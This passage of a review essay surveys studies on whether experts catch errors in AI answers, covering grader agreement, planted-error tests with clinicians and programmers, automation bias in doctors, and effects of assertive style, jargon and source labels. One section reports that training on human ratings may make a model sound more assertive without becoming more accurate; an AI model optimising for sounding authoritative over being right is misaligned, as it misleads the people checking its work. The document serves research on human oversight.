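A smaller exercise in the same paper better shows why people close to a field reject a claim. Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, asked several language models to write up an invented discovery in which LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noted that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO couldn't have detected the event, because the signal from such a heavy system has too low a frequency. A reader who knows the instrument can reject the resulting article from its first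 sentence. Collins is not a physicist, so long contact with a field may be enough to learn this kind of check.

### Would another specialist have said the same?

If one specialist approves an answer and another rejects it, at least one of them may be wrong, unless the question has no settled answer. The superconductivity study could have been a good place to measure such disagreement, but Guo and colleagues report no figure for agreement between graders. Specialists might disagree even about the study's clearest example, the sentence about neutron scattering. Some physicists draw indirect conclusions about pairing from neutron data, so a second grader might have called the sentence misleading instead of false.

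The two physicists who worked with Collins and colleagues both graded the same answers. They never differed by more than two points on the fringe answers about gravitational waves, but they gave 6 and 10 to one of ordinary ChatGPT's answers. Asked whether a deeper law of physics can explain the fine-structure constant, ChatGPT answered that nobody has explained it yet but that a deeper theory probably could. The physicists' own reference answer was only "we don't know yet". Perhaps one of them took marks off for the added speculation and the other considered it reasonable. With only two graders, we can't tell which of them was stricter than most physicists would be.

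Radio astronomers independently graded answers for *MAASAI* (2026), which presents an AI system for analysing astronomical data. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The team could include only 28 answers for most criteria, and 20 for the one about uncertainty and limitations, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about astronomers in general. A language model also graded the answers. Its scores were often close to the astronomers', but it did not consistently rank the same answers higher. An automatic grader's scores can therefore be close to experts' on average without reliably showing which answers the experts would reject.

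Graders can reach more consistent verdicts by agreeing on the right answer first. For *AquiLLM* (2026), members of an astronomy group agreed on reference answers to ten questions during their research meetings, then rated 141 AI answers on a five-point scale. A reference should make it harder for a fluent answer to change a grader's mind about what is right. But it doesn't protect against a mistake the whole group shares, since the same people wrote the reference answers and gave the ratings.

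Reference answers from experts can also be incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares model answers about research into microbes and cancer with the combined answers of experts who had appraised the same papers. It sorts the differences into three categories: points the model left out, points it invented or distorted, and correct points from the papers that the experts left out. A grader who treated every departure from the experts' answers as a mistake would wrongly mark down the points in the last category.

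The choice of expert also matters. The chemists who answered the *ChemExplain* questions averaged 73.3% across chemistry, while one scored 94.1% in his own domain. A panel of chemists may therefore include many who are grading answers to questions they would have got wrong themselves.

### When experts find almost nothing wrong

Chemists and biologists have taken part in fewer studies of this kind, and in some of them they reported hardly any errors. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), immunology and physiology faculty reviewed a model's descriptions of the misconceptions that might lie behind students' wrong answers, and rated 93.8% of them "Excellent". They saw no hallucinations, although one reviewer noticed a small imprecision in the model's reasoning about a physiology question. The paper rightly warns that this does not mean the model was perfect. The reviewers presumably knew the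 course material well, so they probably missed fewer errors than they would have in answers about open research questions.

In *Large Language Models for Education* (2025), judges rated answers to graduate students' questions without being told whether a teaching assistant or an AI system called ChemTAsk had written them. ChemTAsk averaged 4.7 out of 5 for overall correctness and the teaching assistants 4.5, a small but statistically significant difference. The judges could probably recognise many of the AI answers anyway, because ChemTAsk used a lot of headings and other formatting. They caught one clear failure, in which ChemTAsk had misunderstood what the question was about.

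A score of 4.7 can mean that the answers were nearly all correct, or that the judges overlooked some mistakes. High marks from experts are therefore weak evidence that an AI system makes few errors, unless there is some other reason to think the experts would have noticed them. The assistants' score of 4.5 doesn't help to show which explanation is right, because the judges could have overlooked mistakes in those answers too.

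### Trusting AI more after grading it

Grading AI answers may increase scientists' trust in AI. In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models when answering scientific questions* (Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues, 2025), sixteen reviewers, mostly university researchers in food science, chemistry and related fields, graded five models' answers to ten questions about extracting useful compounds from agricultural by-products such as peel and husks. A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche led the project, and all the reviewers were co-authors. Most of the questions were broad, on topics such as the role of solvents or the main challenges of extraction.

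The reviewers didn't know which model had written which answers. They gave marks out of ten based on accuracy, depth, relevance and clarity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of 8.41, followed by Gemini with 7.73 and GPT-4o with 7.60. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 averaged a little over 7, though the paper's text and table differ on which came last. Because each mark combined accuracy with the other qualities, the marks don't show how many factual errors the reviewers noticed. The paper describes one definite failure, which a reader could catch without knowing much chemistry. When the question asked for a case study of a successful extraction, GPT-4o summarised the literature and gave no concrete case.

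Before grading, 3 of the 16 reviewers rated AI tools at 4 or 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness, and afterwards 10 did. The percentages given for the later survey account for only 13 of the 16 people. Ratings of usefulness also rose, and 13 reviewers said they were already using AI or planned to use it more. Their views on whether scientists should disclose their use of AI hardly changed.

This increase in trust might be entirely reasonable, since people who had expected poor answers read fifty fairly good ones. Part of it might also come from taking part in a project about AI. The study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that filled in both surveys without grading anything. The models were from August 2024 and answered general questions, so the reviewers learned little about how the same tools would handle a difficult problem from their own research.

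A reviewer who misses the error in a wrong answer comes away thinking the model did well, just as they would after reading a correct answer. Unless someone later tells reviewers what they missed, their trust will follow the share of answers that look correct to them. That share is higher than the model's actual accuracy if the wrong answers they accept outnumber the correct answers they reject. Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they could not give reviewers this feedback or check whether the new level of trust was justified.

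Evidence from everyday use has the same weakness. In *From Queries to Criteria*, Hyk, McCormick and colleagues (2025) gave astronomers a chatbot for exploring the literature, studied 368 queries over four weeks and interviewed 11 of the astronomers about how they judged the responses. This is good evidence about what astronomers ask and what they look for in an answer, but the interviews would not reveal errors that the astronomers hadn't noticed.

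### Estimating what two graders both missed

Researchers can get a rough idea of the number of missed errors without planting any, if two people grade the same answers independently. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they can't all catch. Suppose one physicist lists 12 errors and another lists 10, with 6 on both lists. The second physicist found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If he finds half of all errors, his 10 finds imply a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 different errors between them, so about 4 escaped both readers. In general, if the graders find a and b errors and have m in common, the estimated total is

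N ≈ a × b / m

The estimate is accurate only if the second grader is no more likely to miss the errors that the first grader missed than any others. The Langley sessions suggest that this assumption often fails. Nine of the ten experts did not set out to check the citations, so two typical experts from that group would probably both miss most false citations. The formula would then underestimate the total number of errors and make the graders look more thorough than they were. The method is worst at revealing errors that most experts in a field tend to overlook, and to count those, researchers need answers whose errors they already know.

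## What do tests with known wrong AI answers show?

Researchers who know in advance which AI answers are wrong can count how many errors reviewers miss. They have done this with doctors, programmers and engineering students. *FindTheFlaws* came closest to doing it with natural scientists and could have done so in its science part, but did not.

### Flawed solutions to graduate science questions

Recchia and colleagues had 20 specialists, called validators, rework the flawed GPQA solutions. The validators knew which solutions were wrong and did not take a detection test.

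A validator also checked a correct solution to each of the 191 questions for problems. GPT-4 had produced these solutions by rewriting the question authors' explanations as numbered steps. The validators were confident that 143 of the solutions had no problems. They revised or rewrote 45, and for the other three they vouched only that the rewriting had added no new errors.

Specialists found something to change in about a quarter of GPT-4's rewrites, but nobody knows what they overlooked in the rest. The team also set aside seven of the original 198 questions because specialists disagreed with the question's author. In 19 cases it changed the answer options, most often because the specialist could not argue well enough for any of the wrong ones. An expert would presumably recognize a wrong answer that another expert can't defend, so the altered questions are probably harder to judge than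 the originals.

Recchia and colleagues report no human detection rate for these solutions, because further specialists would have been expensive and hard to find. Instead, they showed a language model both solutions, labelled correct and flawed, and asked it where the first error was. Its choice matched the specialists' 74% of the time. This figure measures how ambiguous the phrase "first error" is, not how well people detect errors. It's still useful to anyone who wants to measure human detection, since a physicist who objects to step 4 when the answer key puts the error at step 3 may well have understood the problem.

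### Half an hour per answer

The medical part does have human results. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 examination questions and checked that the answers did not appear on the first page of a Google search. GPT-4 had got 255 of the questions wrong, according to the answer key. Two clinicians reviewed each question and could see GPT-4's long answer but not the key. Clinician 1, a medical resident, reviewed all 319. Nine others, mostly British general practitioners, shared the second set of reviews. They could search the web, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

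Clinician 1 chose the same answer as the model on 69.1% of the first 149 questions. If 80% of the model's answers in this batch were wrong, as in the whole set, the clinician agreed with a correct answer on at most 20% of the questions and with a wrong one on at least 49%. Clinician 1 therefore accepted at least 61% of the wrong answers (49/80) and detected at most 39%. The same calculation gives a detection rate of at most 58% for the second group, who agreed with the model 53.7% of the time.

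After the team warned about the model's poor results, Clinician 1's agreement with the model fell to 57.6%, which raises the limit on the detection rate to 53%. The second group's agreement hardly changed, at 54.1%. At least one clinician matched the answer key on 75% of the later questions, compared with 63% of the earlier ones. The later questions may have been easier, but a useful warning would also have increased the percentage.

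Clinicians who had just heard that four in five of the model's answers were wrong still agreed with it more than half the time, which I find more surprising than the change in their agreement. Perhaps they trusted their own reading of each case more than a general statistic, or doubted the answer key.

### When the answer key may be at fault

There was some reason to doubt the answer key. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and based their main results on the other 222. By the counts they give, the model also disagreed with the key on 95 of the 97.

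One explanation is that the model's argument misled both clinicians. Another is that the answer key was wrong, or reflected American practice when the clinicians had mostly learned British practice. Errors in the key are more common among questions selected because a good model failed them. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and a model answers all 30 correctly but gets 12% of the others wrong. The model's answers would then differ from the key on about 146 questions. About a fifth of those differences would come from errors in the key, although the key is wrong on only 3% of all the questions.

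Leaving out the 97 questions removes faulty keys, which would have counted correct reviewers as wrong, but it also removes any errors that fooled both clinicians, which a third clinician is most likely to miss. The 44% detection rate given earlier comes from the remaining questions. The main text attributes it to a single expert, but an appendix describes outside clinicians who were each given individual questions, so the rate may be an average over several people. When choosing among the options, these clinicians agreed with the reference answers only 54% of the time, so competent doctors differ even on the questions that remained.

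### Why other reviewers did much better

*FindTheFlaws* also has results for law, surgery and programming, and the rates are far higher.

| What reviewers judged | Who judged it | Wrong items they rejected | Correct items they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical examination questions | Outside clinicians | 44% of 160 | 8% of 62 |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% of 39 | 9% of 129 |
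| Sentences about law | One expert per sentence | 82% of 196 | 4% of 223 |
| Explanations of whether code works | One programmer each | 92% of 633 | 7% of 319 |
| The code itself | One programmer each | 98% of 317 | 1% of 316 |

The 90% surgical figure shows how much the choice of test items matters. Two reviewers had already gone through model-written arguments sentence by sentence, and the team kept only sentences on which the reviewers agreed. Across all the surgical arguments, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. The 90% excludes sentences on which the reviewers split, where subtle errors would probably be. It is also a majority verdict, so three people can outvote one person's oversight.

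The programmers' results are harder to explain away. They rejected 98% of the faulty programs, even though GPT-4 had inserted the bugs and the team had kept programs whose bugs GPT-4 then failed to find. The programmers had to supply an input on which the program failed if they called it wrong, or four on which it worked if they called it right. They also judged each program before reading any explanation of it, so most already knew the code was faulty by the time they saw a persuasive defence of it.

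The programmers did much worse when an explanation reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In most of these cases, only one of the two programmers noticed any flaw. When the team compared their comments on 314 such explanations, the comments matched in only 26% of cases. Some of this mismatch comes from two people describing the same fault differently, but a reader who already knows that the conclusion is right also has little reason to go through the argument.

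Programmers missed many more errors in an older and better-known study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), which examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. More than half of the answers were incorrect, and participants failed to notice errors in nearly 40% of cases, according to the summary in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). ChatGPT was much weaker then than current models are, so the share of wrong answers is now only of historical interest. The share of missed errors depends more on the people checking the answers and could still be relevant, but the errors have changed too, so the share may be different for a 2026 model.

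### Physics problems with wrong answers from GPT-5.1

Deutsch and Oca ran a small test that is the closest of the studies here to a detection experiment in the natural sciences. They gave 38 engineering students four solutions that GPT-5.1 had written to introductory physics problems, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism. One solution in each pair was wrong. The model made the errors itself, and on both problems it had given the same wrong answer in most of 100 attempts.

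The students rejected wrong solutions 92% of the time (36 of 38 students in mechanics and 34 of 38 in electricity and magnetism). They also rejected correct solutions 21% of the time, and on one problem 12 of the 38 did so. (One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison, but the paper's counts are clear.) If 20% of a model's answers were wrong, a reviewer with these rates would reduce the share of errors among the accepted answers to about 2%.

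These students weren't domain experts, but they caught a much larger share of errors than the clinicians did, probably because of the task. The problems came from standard tests of basic concepts, so a student who has taken the course can work out the answer and compare. The solutions were short, and the students were explicitly asked whether each one was correct. Two wrong solutions are also far too few to represent the errors that models make in physics.

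The paper reports that students who used AI more often scored lower (a correlation of −0.36), and describes this as worse detection of hallucinations. But the score counted all four verdicts, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes students rejected a correct solution. Frequent users may therefore have rejected more correct solutions rather than accepted more wrong ones.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

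The tests described so far asked people to judge an answer. In the physician trials, doctors worked on a case and could use a model's advice, which is closer to how a scientist uses a model at work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered one such trial as *Trust or Verify?* and ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no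 errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These averages understate the effect of the bad advice, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the flawed group and 90.5% in the other. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the flawed group must have been right in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. Some doctors never saw the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

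The trial has no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap could be help that the flawed group didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. A doctor who ignored the bad advice and diagnosed the case alone might also have scored below colleagues with good advice. Other work suggests that wrong advice also does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached with no advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations also made clinicians less accurate.

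*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 follow-up trial that kept the six cases and three errors but used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 physicians. Physicians who saw each recommendation with an estimate of its accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The estimates may have helped them catch errors they would otherwise have missed, but high estimates may also have persuaded them to follow good advice.

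The largest drops in accuracy come from a study that didn't use a language model. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category, but no explanation, that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but the very experienced group still got most of these cases wrong.

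### Giving up a correct answer

In most of these experiments, we can't tell whether a doctor who ended up wrong would have been right without the AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording the doctors' own answers first. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of a system running on Llama 4 Scout, with passages from its sources, and could change their own answers. The invitation did not mention that some of the system's answers were wrong.

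The physicians improved overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to calculate this separately for the questions the system got right and those it got wrong.

| | Physician right before seeing the system's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| System wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |

When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made physicians less accurate than they had been alone. In 48 of the 92 decisions where this happened, the physician had started with the right answer, and in 17 of those 48 the physician gave it up. Second thoughts alone can't explain this, because physicians changed a correct answer in only 6 of the 473 decisions where the system agreed with it.

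Physicians were much more likely to keep their correct answer when they saw no support for the system's wrong answer in the cited passages (23 of 25 decisions) than when they thought at least one passage supported it (8 of 23). Relevant-looking sources may have persuaded them, but Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those who were already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in them. The numbers are also small.

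The session took an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, less than two minutes per question, and the instructions ruled out looking anything up. More time and a textbook might have saved some of the 17 answers. But writing down an answer first should make it easier to notice a disagreement with the model and to stick with one's own answer. A scientist who reads the model's answer first doesn't have that protection, and could accept a wrong result that she would otherwise have rejected.

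### Errors in routine work

Doctors can also miss errors in tasks that don't involve diagnosis. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies before sending. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians didn't address the errors adequately. If that range refers to individual errors, 65–75% of the physicians mishandled each one, which is similar to the miss rate of the BMJ's reviewers. Some physicians may have noticed an error but thought it too minor to fix, so the share who failed to see it may be lower.

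A trial with pathologists gives a more reassuring result. The image model in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) showed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings, one for every ten wrong predictions, met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting wrong AI output. Pathologists' ability to check predictions against the tissue can't fully explain this result, because the radiologists could check the mammograms too. The source of the errors probably also matters. Dratsch and colleagues attached wrong suggestions to cases that readers could mostly get right, whereas a good model's own mistakes are likely to fall on difficult slides, where some pathologists would have been wrong anyway, so the model couldn't have changed their reading from right to wrong.

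### Are doctors and programmers a good guide to scientists?

Programming is a good guide where a scientist can test the answer, for example by rerunning a calculation. I expect experts who do this to catch most errors, perhaps nearly as many as the programmers who had to produce a failing input. But a programmer can test a program in seconds, while testing a proposed synthesis can take a week in the laboratory, and testing a claim about how a protein behaves in living cells may take much longer. A scientist reading such a claim can only compare it with what she knows and can look up, so her position is closer to a doctor's.

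Medicine differs from the natural sciences in ways that could make the doctors' results look worse. Many of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* were generalists, whereas a specialist in superconductors normally reads about superconductors. Right answers in medicine can also depend on national guidelines as well as facts. The review of medical education reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Specializing narrowly should therefore help scientists catch errors, but dermatology physicians working in their own specialty still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the system gave a different one.

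The same review reports that people defer more to an automated answer when it is harder to check independently. If this holds for scientists, a physicist could be very good at catching a wrong sign in a derivation but poor at catching a false claim about an experiment she has never seen done. An average detection rate for physicists would then mean little without a description of the errors they were shown.

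Wrong advice made doctors less accurate in several countries, with both text and images. I would expect it to make scientists less accurate too, since a doctorate in chemistry is unlikely to give complete protection, but I would not assume the effect is the same size. Detection rates range from roughly 30% for errors in drafted messages to 98% for faulty code, and a scientist's rate could plausibly fall anywhere in that range, depending on the question.

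Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Researchers could show new specialists one solution from each of the 191 pairs of GPQA solutions, without saying which were flawed. With 200 verdicts on flawed solutions and a true detection rate of 60%, the margin of error would be about seven points, or somewhat more if specialists differ a lot. Another 200 verdicts on correct solutions would give the false alarm rate. At half an hour each, the 400 verdicts would take 200 hours of specialists' time. Because the errors in these solutions are planted, the test would also need a set of errors that models had made unprompted.

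## Does an authoritative style make experts accept wrong answers?

The doctors and programmers who missed errors in AI answers were mostly reading fluent, assured prose, but those studies didn't compare different styles with the same errors. The experiments closest to that comparison suggest that style affects judgment, mainly among people who can't easily judge the content. Crowdworkers reported fewer errors when answers sounded authoritative. Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations impressed people without training in those subjects, but apparently not people with it.

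None of these experiments gave scientists the same wrong answer from their own field in two different styles. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) wrote in *LLM or Human?* that little is known about how readers perceive research summaries written by language models, or how those perceptions affect their view of the research.

### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, and other instructions to use very simple or very technical language. Paid online crowdworkers then checked the answers for several kinds of error and could look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate how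 many errors there really were.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in authoritative answers about a third as often as in cautious ones, while the researchers found errors about twice as often. The researchers' percentages are consistent with only 14 wrong answers out of 57 authoritative ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones, so the authoritative answers may not really have been worse. But the crowdworkers' reports would imply that authoritative answers were wrong only a third as often, which is very unlikely even with counts this small.

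The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the experiment did not hold the errors fixed. When asked for a sloe gin recipe in the cautious setting, one model wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. In the cautious setting, the model refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% when it had no instruction about tone. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison.

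Lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain why the crowdworkers missed errors. They also checked whether an answer misrepresented the request, for example by changing a fact from the news article it was summarising. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts. The crowdworkers reported such errors in only 2.6% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. For the cautious answers, the figures were much closer, at 8.5% and 14.6%.

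An assured tone could influence readers in two ways. They might rely on it when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer, in which case specialists should be fairly safe. Or it might make them less inclined to check, in which case knowing the subject helps only if specialists use that knowledge. The errors in misrepresenting the request point towards the second explanation, but the conditions also encouraged quick reading. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking two answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes on a pair, whereas a chemist deciding whether to run a reaction has good reason to take longer.

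The comparison between crowdworkers and researchers doesn't show that experts resist an assertive tone either. The researchers specialized in language models, not in gin or the products described, and they knew what the experiment was about. Their judgments served as the answer key, so nobody measured what they missed.

Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality from other crowdworkers. The correlation was strong (0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). In a related test, a refusal lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. Developers who train a model on such ratings may therefore make it more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Llama 2, which was trained on such ratings, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality, but the two models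 differ in many other ways.

### Technical vocabulary

Technical language did not have the same effect in this experiment. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate whether the answers used simple or complex language, and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones. However, readers rated the simple answers as less assertive, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of technical vocabulary from that of tone.

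In a well-known 2008 experiment, Weisberg and colleagues tested a more specific kind of technical language, neuroscience. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, participants read about psychological phenomena and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of each. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Half of each kind also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation. The groups of participants differed in their training, and the first had 81 novices.

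*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports that non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. Neuroscience experts did not, and in some cases they found those explanations less satisfying, presumably because they could see that the extra material explained nothing.

Later experiments found the effect in non-experts again. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes one by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings most for the bad explanations. Experts in that study thought the irrelevant neuroscience made the good explanations worse. In another series, people who compared two explanations usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had a similar effect, even without jargon. These experiments didn't repeat the test of whether experts find explanations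 with irrelevant neuroscience more satisfying.

Empty terminology can have a similar appeal. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that added a name for the phenomenon, even though the name explained nothing. A chemistry student who reads that a reaction is slow because it is "kinetically hindered" may feel that she has learned something, although this only means that the reaction is slow. A chemist would normally ask what hinders it, but might not think to ask a similar question if the answer attributed an unexpected result to an unfamiliar statistical effect.

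### Mathematics

Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that readers in fields with little mathematics are too impressed by it. He recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one of each reader's two abstracts, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

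Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows the average difference in ratings between the abstract with the equation and the one without it, with 95% intervals calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Extra points with the equation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
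| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The equation raised ratings among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, and raised them more in the "other" group. It made little difference, if any, to people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson also counts medicine among the fields where he didn't find the effect, but that group had only 16 people, so he could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the social sciences. Familiarity with research papers in general didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

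In both Weisberg's and Eriksson's experiments, the people who resisted the irrelevant material were those who understood it, whether or not they specialised in the topic it was added to. The abstracts in Eriksson's experiment came from anthropology and sociology, yet the equation still impressed people with social science degrees, who should have been closest to the subject. People trained in science were further from the subject but better able to see that the equation made no sense. Weisberg's neuroscientists judged explanations of psychology in which the irrelevant part was neuroscience.

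An expert may therefore resist an authoritative style in one part of an answer but not in another. A biologist reading about the protein she studies could dismiss a superfluous remark about cell signalling and still be impressed by a page of statistical mechanics. AI answers can combine material from several fields, so a specialist in the topic will often meet methods she doesn't know well. Eriksson cautions that mathematical training might not have caused the difference, since people who choose science degrees differ from others in many ways.

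In both experiments, the added material was irrelevant, so an expert who understood it could fairly easily ignore it. The technical detail in a confident error is usually relevant and supports the conclusion, as the false statement about monopole terms did in the answer about rotor noise, so an expert has to judge whether it is true. Participants in the experiments also rated quality or satisfaction, not whether a claim was correct. Only 12% of Eriksson's participants had a PhD, so most were not domain experts in the sense used here.

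### Citations

References, like equations, can lend authority to an answer. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians more often gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the system's wrong one. Most of the Langley researchers didn't check the citations in the answers they received. But neither team tested the same answer with and without references.

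A fairer test would attach references to a random half of the copies of a wrong answer, and include some references that are real but irrelevant. If experts accepted the answer more often with irrelevant references, the look of the citations would be influencing them. If only relevant references had an effect, the experts might be responding to evidence, as they should, even when it supports a false conclusion.

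### The name of the source

A label can change how people judge an answer even when the wording stays the same. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) tested 103 adults, about half of them university students. Each participant judged 30 answers to short mathematical problems. The researchers had written all the answers but told participants that half came from ChatGPT and half from a "Computer", and they randomised which set of problems carried which label.

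Twenty of the problems were trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, because if it cost 10, the bat would cost €1.10 and the two together €1.20. The other ten problems were simple sums with correct answers.

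| Answer shown | Accepted with "ChatGPT" label | Accepted with "Computer" label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trick question | 54.2% | 50.3% |
| Correct answer to a trick question | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| Correct answer to a simple sum | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| All answers | 68.0% | 63.4% |

The ChatGPT label raised acceptance by 4.6 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.4). When Fabio and colleagues analysed the three kinds of answer separately, only the difference for simple sums was statistically significant. Part of that difference came from nine participants who had rejected at least two correct sums. Without them, the acceptance rates were about 99% and 96%.

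The experiment does not settle whether the label makes people accept wrong answers, because the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall in acceptance to a rise of about ten points. Acceptance of correct answers to the trick questions rose by nearly as much as acceptance of wrong answers. If these differences are real, the label made people more willing to accept any answer without changing how well they told right from wrong.

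The participants couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones on the trick questions under either label. They accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. People who can't judge an answer have little besides the label to rely on, so the label could affect experts less when they can work out the answer and more when they can't.

A comparison with unlabelled answers would be more informative, and the paper contains a rough one. Before the main experiment, 35 other people judged the same problems with no source given and accepted 35–38% of the wrong answers, compared with 50–54% in the main experiment. A machine label of either kind may have made people less critical, but the team did not assign people to the two groups at random, so something else could explain the difference.

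Labels can also make people more sceptical. Fabio and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers considered headlines less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. A reader's reaction probably depends on what they think AI is good at. Many people may trust ChatGPT with arithmetic but not with the news, and a chemist may trust a model to balance an equation but not to predict a yield.

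Outside experiments, a label usually comes with a particular format. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports that the format of false medical information can change how credible people find it, even if they have experience with technology. That experience is different from medical knowledge, so the result doesn't show how a doctor would react to the same text.

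### Fabricated abstracts and emergency physicians

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each judged four medical abstracts that GPT-5 had written. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The trial did not test the effect of writing style.

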